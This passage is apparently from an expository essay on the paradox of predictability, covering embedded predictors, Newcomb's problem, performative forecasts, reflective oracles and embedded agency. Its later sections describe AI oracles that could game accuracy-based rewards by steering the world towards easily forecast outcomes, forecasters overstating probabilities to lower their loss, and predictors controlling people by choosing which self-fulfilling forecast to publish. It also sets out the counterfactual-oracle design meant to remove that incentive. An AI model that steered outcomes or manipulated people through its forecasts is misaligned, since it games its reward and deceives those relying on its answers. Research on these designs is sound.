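This is a good reply to the version with two calculators, but it doesn't help a predictor that faces the box. The box waits for its input without calculating anything about the demon, so the demon can take a million years to provide it. Ismael observes that what matters here is the causal order, in which the prediction comes first and the box responds to it.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers reduced this version to a pair of equations in 2010. In their example, as Takács reports it, a predictor must print P, which is either 0 or 1, on a slip of paper before another system performs an action E, which is also 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires E = P, but a contrary system makes E = 1 − P. The two equations give P = 1/2, which the predictor isn't allowed to print. Rummens and Cuypers concluded that the paradox needs an embedded predictor, a prediction that reaches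 its subject, and a subject that acts contrary to it. If any of these is missing, the equations either have a solution or don't arise.

### Ismael's solution

The equations show that the prediction must fail, but not what is wrong with the idea of an embedded demon. Ismael compares the problem to time travel. In a deterministic world, anything that had the complete state of the past would in effect have information about the future. If it passed this information to a contrary box, the box could use it to prevent that future.

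Ismael takes an example of the same structure from the philosopher of physics John Earman. A rocket will fire a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and a sensor turns the switch on if it detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires, the probe arrives earlier and stops it from firing. If it doesn't fire, no probe arrives, so it fires. Consistent histories exist, but in each one something has to go wrong, such as the sensor jamming, and the world's initial conditions have to guarantee that accident. This may be acceptable as a peculiarity of time travel, but it would be very odd in a world without time travel, where the laws let people set up a predictor and a box as they please. She therefore suspects that an embedded demon needs information that no part of the world can have.

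In a Newtonian world, a list of everything you know to have happened up to 11:59 does not guarantee that a box will flash red at noon. The list could be true and still omit a body moving fast enough to smash the box before then. You could add this body to the list, but there might be another. Past events settle the future only together with the further fact that there is nothing else. An embedded predictor cannot come across this *totality fact* as it would a local fact, and however many facts it collects, they will not establish that the collection is complete.

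(Gravity complicates the example. It acts at any distance in Newton's theory, so an unlisted body would already have pulled slightly on everything in the list, and a very careful observer might have noticed. The argument is cleanest for forces that act only at short range.)

Einstein's special theory of relativity removes this difficulty but creates another. Nothing travels faster than light, so only a limited region can affect the box by noon. Physicists call the set of all events that could influence a given event its *past light cone*. A complete slice through the flash's past light cone at any one earlier time is enough to settle what happens. But the predictor has its own, smaller past light cone.

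Suppose the predictor must announce its answer at 11:59. By then, it can have learnt about events at 11:00 that were up to 59 light-minutes away, but events at 11:00 that were up to 60 light-minutes away can affect the box by noon. The region between these distances is a shell one light-minute thick, or about 18 million kilometres. A burst of radiation that left the shell for the box at 11:00 would strike it after the announcement and before noon, and no instrument beside the predictor could detect it before the announcement. If the prediction comes one second before the flash, the shell is 300,000 kilometres thick. The shell disappears only when the prediction comes no earlier than the event.

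Ismael denies that the burst was already on its way at 11:59, unknown to the predictor. In special relativity, observers who move in different ways disagree about whether an event in the shell happened before or after the announcement, and none of them has a better claim to be right. On her view, these events are in no sense already settled from where the predictor stands, so knowledge of the total state is "information from the future".

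She uses this to separate two claims that people often confuse. *Laplacean determinism* holds that the state of the whole universe at one time settles the rest of its history. *Causal determinism* holds that earlier events necessitate every event. Standard classical theories satisfy the first but not the second, because the events an observer can count as earlier never include everything needed to necessitate a later one. A predictor inside the world could get the data for a perfect prediction only if causal determinism were true.

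The other half of Ismael's solution covers cases where the predictor's own answer is among the causes of the event. Even if nothing arrives from the shell and the predictor has all the other data it needs, it still has to know what will go into the box, which is its own prediction. If it settles on "green", it should change its answer to "red", and then back to "green". The data affect the flash only through the prediction it announces. Ismael calls such disturbances *interference effects*. They hardly matter for predicting the tides in New Zealand, but they matter a great deal in elections and on the stock market, where people act on published forecasts.

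Light cones explain why no embedded predictor can have Laplace's data with certainty, whether or not the world contains contrary boxes. Interference explains why an announcement to such a box *always* fails. Light cones can't explain this, because the failure requires only the box and the announcement, not radiation arriving from a billion kilometres away.

### Replies to Ismael

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that one can resolve the paradox without ruling out an embedded demon. Suppose I claim to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and add that my prediction will make you choose something else. My claim contradicts itself, even though it involves neither determinism nor a demon. They also describe a being that calculates nothing and instead receives information from the future. It too would fail if it told a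 contrary device what the device was going to do. The contradiction comes from combining a correct predictor with someone or something that defies the prediction, so it gives no reason to call the predictor impossible by itself. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) likewise denies that the paradox has any implication for the predictability of deterministic systems.

Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but wants an explanation of why, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true to one that shows only that it is true. He doesn't think Ismael has found one. One of his counterexamples is a world like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could tour all of it, note the state of every cell, and use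 the rules to work out the total state at some past moment. Light cones and undiscovered bodies wouldn't limit what the inhabitant could learn, but a contrary device would still cause the same problem.

His other objection is that the predictor needn't know the total state. Suppose it has collected many facts in a Newtonian world and guesses that there are no more. If the guess is true, its calculation should work just as well as if it had known. Ismael's argument from totality may show that nobody could be certain of having the complete list, but Dorst is right that it can't rule out having it by luck.

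Dorst's own explanation relies on a Humean view of laws of nature. *Humeans*, named after David Hume, think that laws summarise everything that ever happens and do not force it to happen. Dorst compares laws to a melody, which depends on its notes and doesn't produce them. The announcement and the flash that falsifies it are among the events that the laws summarise, so what the laws are depends partly on what the box does. If the predictor had the right state and calculated correctly, it must therefore have been wrong about the laws. For this to work, Dorst has to deny that there are already facts about the future when the predictor makes its guess. He admits that this denial fits badly with relativity.

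That is a lot to accept for the sake of an explanation, and Dorst's best example doesn't require it. In the example, Avi has made an educated guess about the laws and the total state of the world at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to build a contrary device, use her guess to calculate what the device will do, and feed the result into the device. Dorst says Avi should lose confidence in her guess as soon as she hears of the plan, which is strange if the guess is about matters settled long ago.

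But the contradiction arises only if Avi's guess is right, Trey calculates correctly, he feeds in the result, and the device works. Avi can keep her guess and doubt Trey's calculation. To predict the device, Trey has to predict what he will feed into it, which is the result of the calculation he is still doing. If Avi's guess is true, it implies that Trey will fail somewhere, perhaps by never finishing or by making a mistake. This is no stranger than failing to write on a blank card a word that will not be on the card.

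Victor Gijsbers held instead that every example of the paradox rests on the undecidability that Alan Turing discovered in the halting problem. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that Gijsbers's own example is technically correct but artificial, and that in other examples everything remains decidable. Suppose the predictor's program always prints 0, and the contrary system therefore does 1. The predictor can work this out and store the correct answer, 1, in its memory, but it can't print the answer without making it false. Rummens seems right, because checking two lamps does not require a theorem about all possible computer programs.

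### Wolpert's two theorems about Laplace's demon

In all of these cases, the predictor has to tell somebody something. David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) sets out a result that holds without a contrary box, and even if the predictor tells nobody anything.

He starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe, each one complete from beginning to end. An *inference device* consists of two functions on these histories. The setup function X gives the device's setting in each history, including the question it considers. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Both answers must occur in some history. Now let Γ be any feature of the world that can vary from one history to another, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, it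 has some setting x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = +1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

In other words, for each value that Γ could have, there is a way of setting up the device that guarantees a correct answer to the question of whether Γ has that value. Wolpert gives a miniature example with only three histories, which we can read as a weather forecast:

| History | Question considered (X) | Answer (Y) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
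|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| b | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| c | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

The device answers correctly in all three histories, so it infers the state of the sky. The question about clouds comes up only in history b, where the sky is clear, so the device would meet the definition even if it always answered no to that question. Wolpert makes the definition this weak on purpose, and anything that can't meet it can't meet a stricter one either.

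His *first demon theorem* says that for any device there is a function that the device does not infer. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let Γ be the device's own answer, Y.
2. If the device inferred Y, it would have a setting that guaranteed a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?"
3. In every history with that setting, its answer would then be yes exactly when its answer was no.
4. No history is like that, and at least one history has the setting, so the device does not infer Y.

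The weather device's answers would be wrong if the question were "Is your answer no?" In history a it answers yes, when the correct reply would be no, and in histories b and c it answers no, when the correct reply would be yes.

The question need not mention the predictor. Suppose the predictor hears a question in the morning and answers at eleven. Each possible state of the world at eleven in which it is answering yes leads, under the laws, to a state at noon, and V′ is the set of these noon states. The question "Will the world be outside V′ at noon?" is about the positions and velocities of particles at noon. But if the laws never lead two different states to the same later state, the world will be outside V′ at noon exactly when the predictor's answer at eleven was not yes.

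More computing power doesn't help, because the proof assumes nothing about speed, memory or the laws of physics. Wolpert points out that it holds even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for devices that can send signals faster than light or solve problems no Turing machine can solve. Adding a second demon for the question that defeats the first, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't help either. The three together are one device that gives one answer, so the theorem applies to them too.

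Ismael makes a related point against Seth Lloyd, who thought that people feel free because no general method of finding out what they will decide is quicker than deciding. She replies that if there were a quicker method, a person could use it, learn the result, and do something else.

Wolpert's definition of inference doesn't depend on when anything happens, so it includes observation and memory as well as prediction, and the theorem also covers reports that a device makes after the event. In a deterministic world, the complete state at nine o'clock already settles what the device will answer at ten. If we ask the device at ten whether the state at nine was one of those that lead to the answer "no", it can't answer correctly, even with a perfect record of the past.

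His *second demon theorem* is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other.

Suppose two distinguishable devices, Alice and Bob, could each infer the other's answer. To guarantee a correct reply to "Is Bob's answer yes?", Alice would need a setting that makes her answer the same as Bob's. To guarantee a correct reply to "Is Alice's answer no?", Bob would need a setting that makes his answer the opposite of Alice's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both settings, and in that history their answers would have to be both the same and different. This is impossible, so in any collection of devices that are distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

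Under these theorems, there may still be some device that can infer any given fact, though not one device for all facts. A computer that can't correctly answer whether its own answer is no can forecast the weather just as well. The limit matters in practice when a device's answers affect something people care about. For example, if a dam's gates open when a computer answers yes and stay shut when it answers no, whether the valley floods can depend on the computer's answer about the flood.

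An outside demon escapes the first theorem because its answer is not part of any history in U. Dorst adds that such a being could watch the universe unfold and correctly predict every contrary device in it. This holds only while it keeps quiet, since a message from outside is an event inside the world once somebody receives it, and a contrary box can respond to it like any other input. The demon would still know which lamp was going to flash. It could not truthfully tell the box. (Rummens suspects that the idea of an outside predictor is too vague to be useful, because nobody has said exactly what powers it is supposed to have.)

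### The sealed envelope

Even an embedded predictor can avoid the contrary device by keeping its prediction from the subject. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) imagines that Alice predicts what Bob will do and seals the prediction in an envelope, which Bob opens only after he has acted. She could also send him a *cryptographic commitment*, a coded message that fixes her prediction in advance but can't be read until she releases the key. Either way, Bob can't see the prediction in time to defy it, but he can check afterwards whether it was right. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would change Bob's idea of himself just as radically as hearing the predictions beforehand would.

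To simulate Bob, Alice needs only a little more computing power than he has, so she needn't be a demon, and nothing in the paradox prevents her from having that much. Aaronson therefore sets aside both self-reference and computing time as reasons to think people unpredictable. For him, the open question is whether physics would let Alice gather enough information about Bob without destroying him.

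Hiding the prediction, as with the envelope, also works for the box. If one person types "green" into the box, a second person who knows this can write "red" on a hidden card. The box then flashes red, so the hidden prediction is correct.

A hidden prediction is safe only while it has no effect on its subject, and Rummens warns that even using it secretly can reveal it. Suppose a gambler knows that the box will flash red and, without telling anyone, bets enough on red to shift the odds. If the box is built to read the odds and flash the less favoured colour, the bet makes the prediction false.

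### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's problem* the predictor acts on a hidden prediction, and the person it predicts knows this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. If it expected the chooser to take only the closed box, it put the million inside. Otherwise it left that box empty.

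| | Predictor expected the closed box only | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theorists* judge an action by how good the outcome is likely to be, given the news that one has performed it. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the chooser makes. Then the expected values are

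closed box only: p · 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) · 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking only the closed box has the higher value when

p · 1,000,000 > (1 − p) · 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to p > 0.5005. So a predictor that is right slightly more than 50.05% of the time is enough to favour the closed box, and this is barely better than tossing a coin. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

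*Causal decision theorists* reply that the choice is excellent evidence about what the predictor did, but can't change what is already in the box. Let q be the probability that the million is there. The closed box alone is worth q · 1,000,000, and both boxes are worth q · 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, even if the predictor has never made a mistake.

One objection to taking both boxes is that people who take only the closed box end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewarded those people in advance for being disposed to choose badly. They add that someone who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 could not have got more by choosing differently, because the closed box was already empty. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right. The dispute doesn't depend on the predictor being perfect, so the limits on embedded predictors don't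 resolve it.

Newcomb's problem depends on the chooser being unable to see inside the closed box. If the box were made of glass, a sufficiently stubborn person could act as a contrary device and defeat any prediction. This person would take both boxes if the million was there, and only the glass box if it was empty, leaving the $1,000 behind.

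## How a prediction becomes advice

A prediction states what will happen, but someone who wants advice needs to know what would happen under each action they are considering. Laplace's intelligence does not compare these outcomes. If the laws and the present state allow only one future, they already settle what the person will do, so a calculation that starts from the actual state never shows what would follow from the other actions.

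### Two ways to make sense of "what if"

A captain carrying crates of medicine to an island sails north at noon. Would more crates have arrived if she had sailed south? If the laws of nature stay the same, her sailing south requires a different state of the world at noon, and therefore at every earlier time. Many different pasts would lead to her sailing south, and in some of them the weather is different too.

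In 1979 David Lewis proposed keeping the actual past until just before the decision, when a small, local event breaks the laws. For instance, a few neurons fire that would otherwise have stayed quiet. Afterwards the laws hold as usual. Laplace's demon could easily do this for each action by copying the actual state, changing the neurons, and running the laws forward. The answer is slightly vague, because many small changes could turn the ship south, and the ship would fare differently if the captain changed her mind than if she had a stroke and fell against the wheel.

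The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a list of rules, each of which works out one quantity from its causes. For the captain the list could be:

- Weather: calm on 70% of days and stormy on the rest.
- Route: south if the weather is calm, north if it is stormy.
- Delivery: 60 crates by the northern route; by the southern route, 100 crates in calm weather and none in a storm.

To find out what would happen if she sailed south, Pearl deletes the rule for the route, writes "south" in its place, and leaves the other rules alone. He calls this an *intervention* and writes it do(south). The expected deliveries are

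E(crates | south) = 100

E(crates | do(south)) = 0.7 · 100 + 0.3 · 0 = 70

The captain has recorded 100 crates for every southern voyage, because she goes south only in calm weather. An adviser who mistook that figure for the effect of going south would send her there every day, and her average would fall from 88 crates to 70.

Lewis's and Pearl's methods for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently both hold the weather fixed. They also hold the contents of Newcomb's closed box fixed, so an adviser using either method would recommend taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists would reject that advice, so choosing a method for answering "what if" questions also means choosing between decision theories.

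### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that works out its own behaviour can go wrong even when the right choice is obvious. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If it is certain that it will take the $10, it can't calculate the usual conditional probability of any result given that it takes the $5, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero.

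Suppose the agent uses logical proof instead. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whichever note the agent takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $10 would pay more.

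Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. If a proof of P exists, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" sentence whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying the two programs.
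4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical mistake, but P is useless as advice, since its second half is true only because the agent does not take the $10.

The obvious repairs help only partly. The agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds. That works in this simple world, but in a world whose program is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action avoids the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. A robot that almost always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged robot would come to harm.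 It would then avoid the right-hand path because it associates turning right with damage, whatever the path is like.

The agent could also learn from experience by occasionally trying each action at random. But an action can have different results as a rare accident than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's program. The candidate might go unpunished for a single random theft, but would not get the job if its policy were to steal.

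People who look at the problem from outside don't find it hard because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, they have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine replacing that agent with a different one. An outside adviser has this view of the situation, which the agent itself lacks.

### Forecasts that remain true once published

A message from outside the world also removes the original difficulty about determinism. If such a message reaches the captain at noon, the message and the state of the world at noon together determine what she does. The adviser can work out one complete future for each message it could send, without breaking any law inside the world or deleting any rule.

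Write m for the message and F(m) for what then happens. If the message is itself a forecast of what will happen, it is true only if

m = F(m)

A message that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point* of F. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on price forecasts and one by Herbert Simon on election polls. All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed bounds and varies continuously with the forecast.

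Consider a poll that tells voters that a share p of them will support a candidate, after which a share 0.3 + 0.5p actually does. If the pollster publishes 50%, she gets 55%. If she publishes 70%, she gets 65%. For the forecast to come true,

p = 0.3 + 0.5p

so p = 0.6, and no other figure works. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a general model of this kind, in which the result is a weighted average of the forecast and what would have happened without it. Here both weights are one half, and 60% would have voted for the candidate anyway.

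In that model, the forecast that is accurate once published is always the same as the one that is accurate if kept private, but this is not true in general. The paper also models an election in which near-certain forecasts keep supporters at home and pull the candidate's chance of winning towards 50%. If the candidate would have a 90% chance with no forecast, publishing "90%" lowers it to about 64%. The only forecast that is accurate once published is about 78%.

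### Why continuity matters

Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the result up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for F starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If F is continuous, its curve must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast would come true when published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

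This shows that a true forecast exists, but not how to find one. A pollster might try repeatedly replacing the published figure with the vote it would produce. In the poll above this works, since 50% leads to 55%, then 57.5%, and gradually towards 60%. But suppose voters favour the underdog so strongly that a published share p produces a vote of 1 − p. A forecast of 50% would come true, but a pollster who started at 40% would alternate between 40% and 60% forever. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected a critic who thought their theorem was about a converging series of corrections.

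A jump in F can remove the fixed point. If supporters become complacent once a poll gives their candidate half the vote, the result might be 55% for any published figure below 50% and 45% for any other, so no published figure would be correct. The contrary device is the extreme case, since it has only two possible messages and F swaps them.

The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education* that Simon could not use Brouwer's theorem, because it doesn't apply to discrete choices such as votes. He was strictly right, but the objection often makes little difference in a large electorate. Suppose there are 10,000 voters and each changes sides at a different published figure. The vote count then never jumps by more than one vote, so some forecast must be within one vote of the truth. The objection is serious when many people react at the same figure, and decisive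 when the whole electorate is one person with two lamps. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Simon's 1954 result has withstood several mathematical objections, although some authors think social reactions are so rarely continuous that the result hardly ever applies.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole of F, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a human forecaster might never find the right figure even if one exists. Laplace's demon would know F, so its only problem would be a missing fixed point.

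### Restoring a fixed point by randomising

In computability theory, an *oracle* is a black box that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program returns 1 with a probability above a given threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

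Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is above one half, the oracle has to answer yes every time. Then q = 1 and the program never returns 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below one half, the oracle has to answer no every time. Then q = 0 and the program always returns 1, which is also a contradiction.
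- If 1 − q is exactly one half, the oracle is free to answer yes half the time, and everything is consistent.

Fallenstein and colleagues used an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. The theorem covers rules that permit a range of values at some points. In this case, the oracle's answer can have a range of odds at the threshold. The argument would fail if the answer had to jump from "no" to "yes" there. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a simpler version of the proof.

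A prediction chosen by tossing a coin still fails once someone types it into a contrary device. The demon can still truthfully say that the two colours were equally likely before the toss, unless the device can foresee how the coin will land.

The same oracle lets an agent choose sensibly between the $5 and the $10. The agent evaluates each action by replacing the output of its own decision-making part, much as Pearl replaces a rule. Let the $10 be worth 1 and the $5 be worth 0.5. It sets up a program that returns 1 with probability

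(1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. A yes means that the $10 is better, so the agent takes it. The spurious proof never comes up, because the agent does not reason from the fact that it will leave one of the notes behind.

Randomising can also help when F jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always learn to make calibrated forecasts from observed results, without knowing F and however abruptly people react. Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

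Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be nearly worthless. Suppose the favourite in an election wins if the published chance of winning is below 50% and loses otherwise. If a forecaster picks 49.9% or 50.1% by coin toss each time, the favourite will win half the time, and tests that vary smoothly with the published figure will detect almost no error. Yet the forecasts don't indicate who will win, unless somebody notices that the favourite wins every time the figure is 49.9% and never when it is 50.1%.

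### What obedience changes

An obedient agent does whatever the adviser tells it. If m is an instruction and F(m) is the action that follows, then F(m) = m for every m. "You will sail north" comes true if the adviser sends it, and so does "you will sail south". Every instruction is a fixed point, so requiring accuracy rules out no action, whereas it left only one possible poll. In an adviser and agent pair, the goal has to determine which instruction the adviser sends.

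Accuracy still matters for the consequences. "Sail north and you will deliver 60 crates" is true in the captain's world, while "sail north and you will deliver 100" is false. The adviser therefore computes the full outcome that each instruction would lead to, call it W(m), and sends the instruction with the highest value:

choose m to maximise v(W(m))

where v measures how well an outcome serves the goal. The adviser doesn't have to predict which instruction it will send, so it avoids the reasoning that traps the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

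Rewarding the adviser for accuracy instead could lead to bad advice. Suppose the weather is pure chance. A forecast of 60 crates for the northern route is always right, while the best single forecast for the southern route is right only 70% of the time. An adviser rewarded only for accuracy would send the ship north, even though the southern route delivers ten more crates on average.

### A rival who overhears

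Obedience removes the fixed-point problem only for the agent's own actions. Suppose the captain can land at an eastern or a western harbour, and a rival wants to intercept her. If the rival overhears the instruction and waits at the harbour it names, the captain loses her cargo whichever harbour she is told to use. She still obeys, so "you will land in the east" comes true. But "land in the east, because the rival will be in the west" becomes false when the rival hears it, and so does the same message with the harbours exchanged. In both cases the rival acts as a contrary device, doing the opposite of what the message predicts.

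Suppose an agent must send each cargo to one of two harbours, and loses it if a rival is watching the one she picks. If the rival hears the demon's advice and watches whichever harbour it names, she will lose the cargo if she follows the advice, even though the demon knows exactly how the rival will respond to each message. Sealed orders solve this because the rival can't read them, so the demon can send her to the harbour the rival isn't watching. If the rival can hear the advice but can't see a coin she tosses at the last moment, the demon can tell her to choose by coin toss, which saves half the cargoes on average.

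If the rival has an equally good adviser, each adviser has to predict the other's message. Fallenstein and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, but agents that consult a reflective oracle reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player then chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so the captain again saves half her cargoes, however good her adviser is.

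### When several forecasts would come true

If F has more than one fixed point, the predictor decides which future happens by choosing which truth to publish. A bank run is the standard case. Palacio-Vera describes the depositors as "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. Suppose that a published forecast that a share m of them will withdraw their money leads a share

F(m) = m²(3 − 2m)

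to do so. Then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points. The forecasts "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" are both perfectly accurate, and the bank survives only if the forecaster chooses the right one.

Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a way for a predictor to control people by selecting among the consistent predictions. But the people determine which predictions are consistent by deciding in advance how they will respond. Similarly, a government that insures deposits changes F so that forecasting a panic no longer causes one.

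A single fixed point doesn't always remove the temptation to influence the result. People who pay forecasters often use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score to an honest probability as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, for every strict rule of this kind, there are cases in which the forecast does affect the event and the only fixed point fails to earn the best score. The poll provides an example if we read it as a chance. Suppose a published probability p that a bill will pass makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.5p, and the forecaster loses the square of her error. Her expected loss works out as

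0.3 − 0.1p

If the forecaster gives the honest answer, 0.6, the loss is 0.24. Reporting p = 1 lowers the loss to 0.20, even though the bill then passes only 80% of the time, because overstating the chance makes the bill's outcome easier to predict.

A forecaster can become more accurate by understanding the world better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to forecast, which they call *steering*. A score based only on accuracy rewards both.

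### Answering as if nobody will read

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* that gains nothing from steering. Occasionally, at random, the system hides its answer from everyone. An automatic judge then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Whenever people do read an answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever the answer was and whatever they do with it. Its best policy is therefore to report

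E(outcome | nobody reads the answer)

which is the outcome that would follow silence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) depicts the design as two copies of the world side by side, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, and nothing the answer does in the other copy can affect it.

People often want a warning they can keep from coming true by acting on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that such a warning is the best answer when people ask which dangers lie ahead.

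The cost is that published answers can be wrong about the world in which people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company's published forecast changed its profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 in silence, the trained oracle forecasts 6, and the company then earns

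0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8

Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

Hiding answers also means that people have to go without some of them, because the oracle learns only from the hidden cases. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must still test the treatment in those cases, or the judge has no result to check the forecast against. People also mustn't put a hidden question to a second oracle of the same kind, because the first could anticipate this and take the second's answer into account in its forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the system uses for planning.

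An obedient agent has a more basic problem. It needs to know what will happen if it follows each possible instruction, and a forecast of what happens when no instruction arrives doesn't include that information.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent without an outside adviser has to predict a world that contains itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. AIXI is separate from its environment, and no computer can run it. The agents in the new theory instead assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as what they observe.

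The theory requires the agent to give the actual universe a probability above zero from the start, which is called the *grain-of-truth* condition. This is hard to guarantee when several such agents meet. Suppose two agents each have a list of strategies the other might use. If the first agent's best strategy is missing from the second agent's list, adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its own best strategy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. The lists have to form a fixed point, meaning that they include the best strategies of agents that use them.

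Meulemans and colleagues proved that a predictor with this property exists, and they present it, under the name *Reflective Universal Inductor*, as an alternative to reflective oracles. It covers all computable universes, gives more weight to simple ones, and can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They also proved that agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition eventually come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself. Those beliefs are guaranteed to match the real similarities only under further conditions.

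The agents in this theory treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do, as evidential decision theorists recommend, whereas Pearl would model the choice as an intervention. Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An intervention changes one agent's choice and leaves the other's alone, so it favours defecting. An agent in this theory cooperates if it recognises the other as its exact copy, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

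These are idealised agents, and proving that a predictor exists is not the same as building one. The convergence theorem behind the results also covers only the history that actually occurs. An agent may come to predict that history perfectly and still be wrong about an action it never takes. If it always takes the $5, nothing it observes will correct a false belief about what would happen if it took the $10.

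## The demon as adviser to an obedient agent with any goal

In two sentences of his 2013 paper, Armstrong imagines Laplace's demon as a supercomputer outside the universe that has as much computing power as it needs and "a decent understanding of the laws of physics", can reason with probabilities, and predicts what will happen. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has a measurable goal. Together they would be an "ultimate agent". The goal could be almost anything, so he concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems true in the extreme theoretical case.

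He leaves out the steps in between, but they are easy to supply:

1. The goal is measurable, so some rule v gives every possible future a number for how well it serves the goal.
2. The demon compares the instructions it could send and picks the one with the highest expected value, and the agent carries it out.
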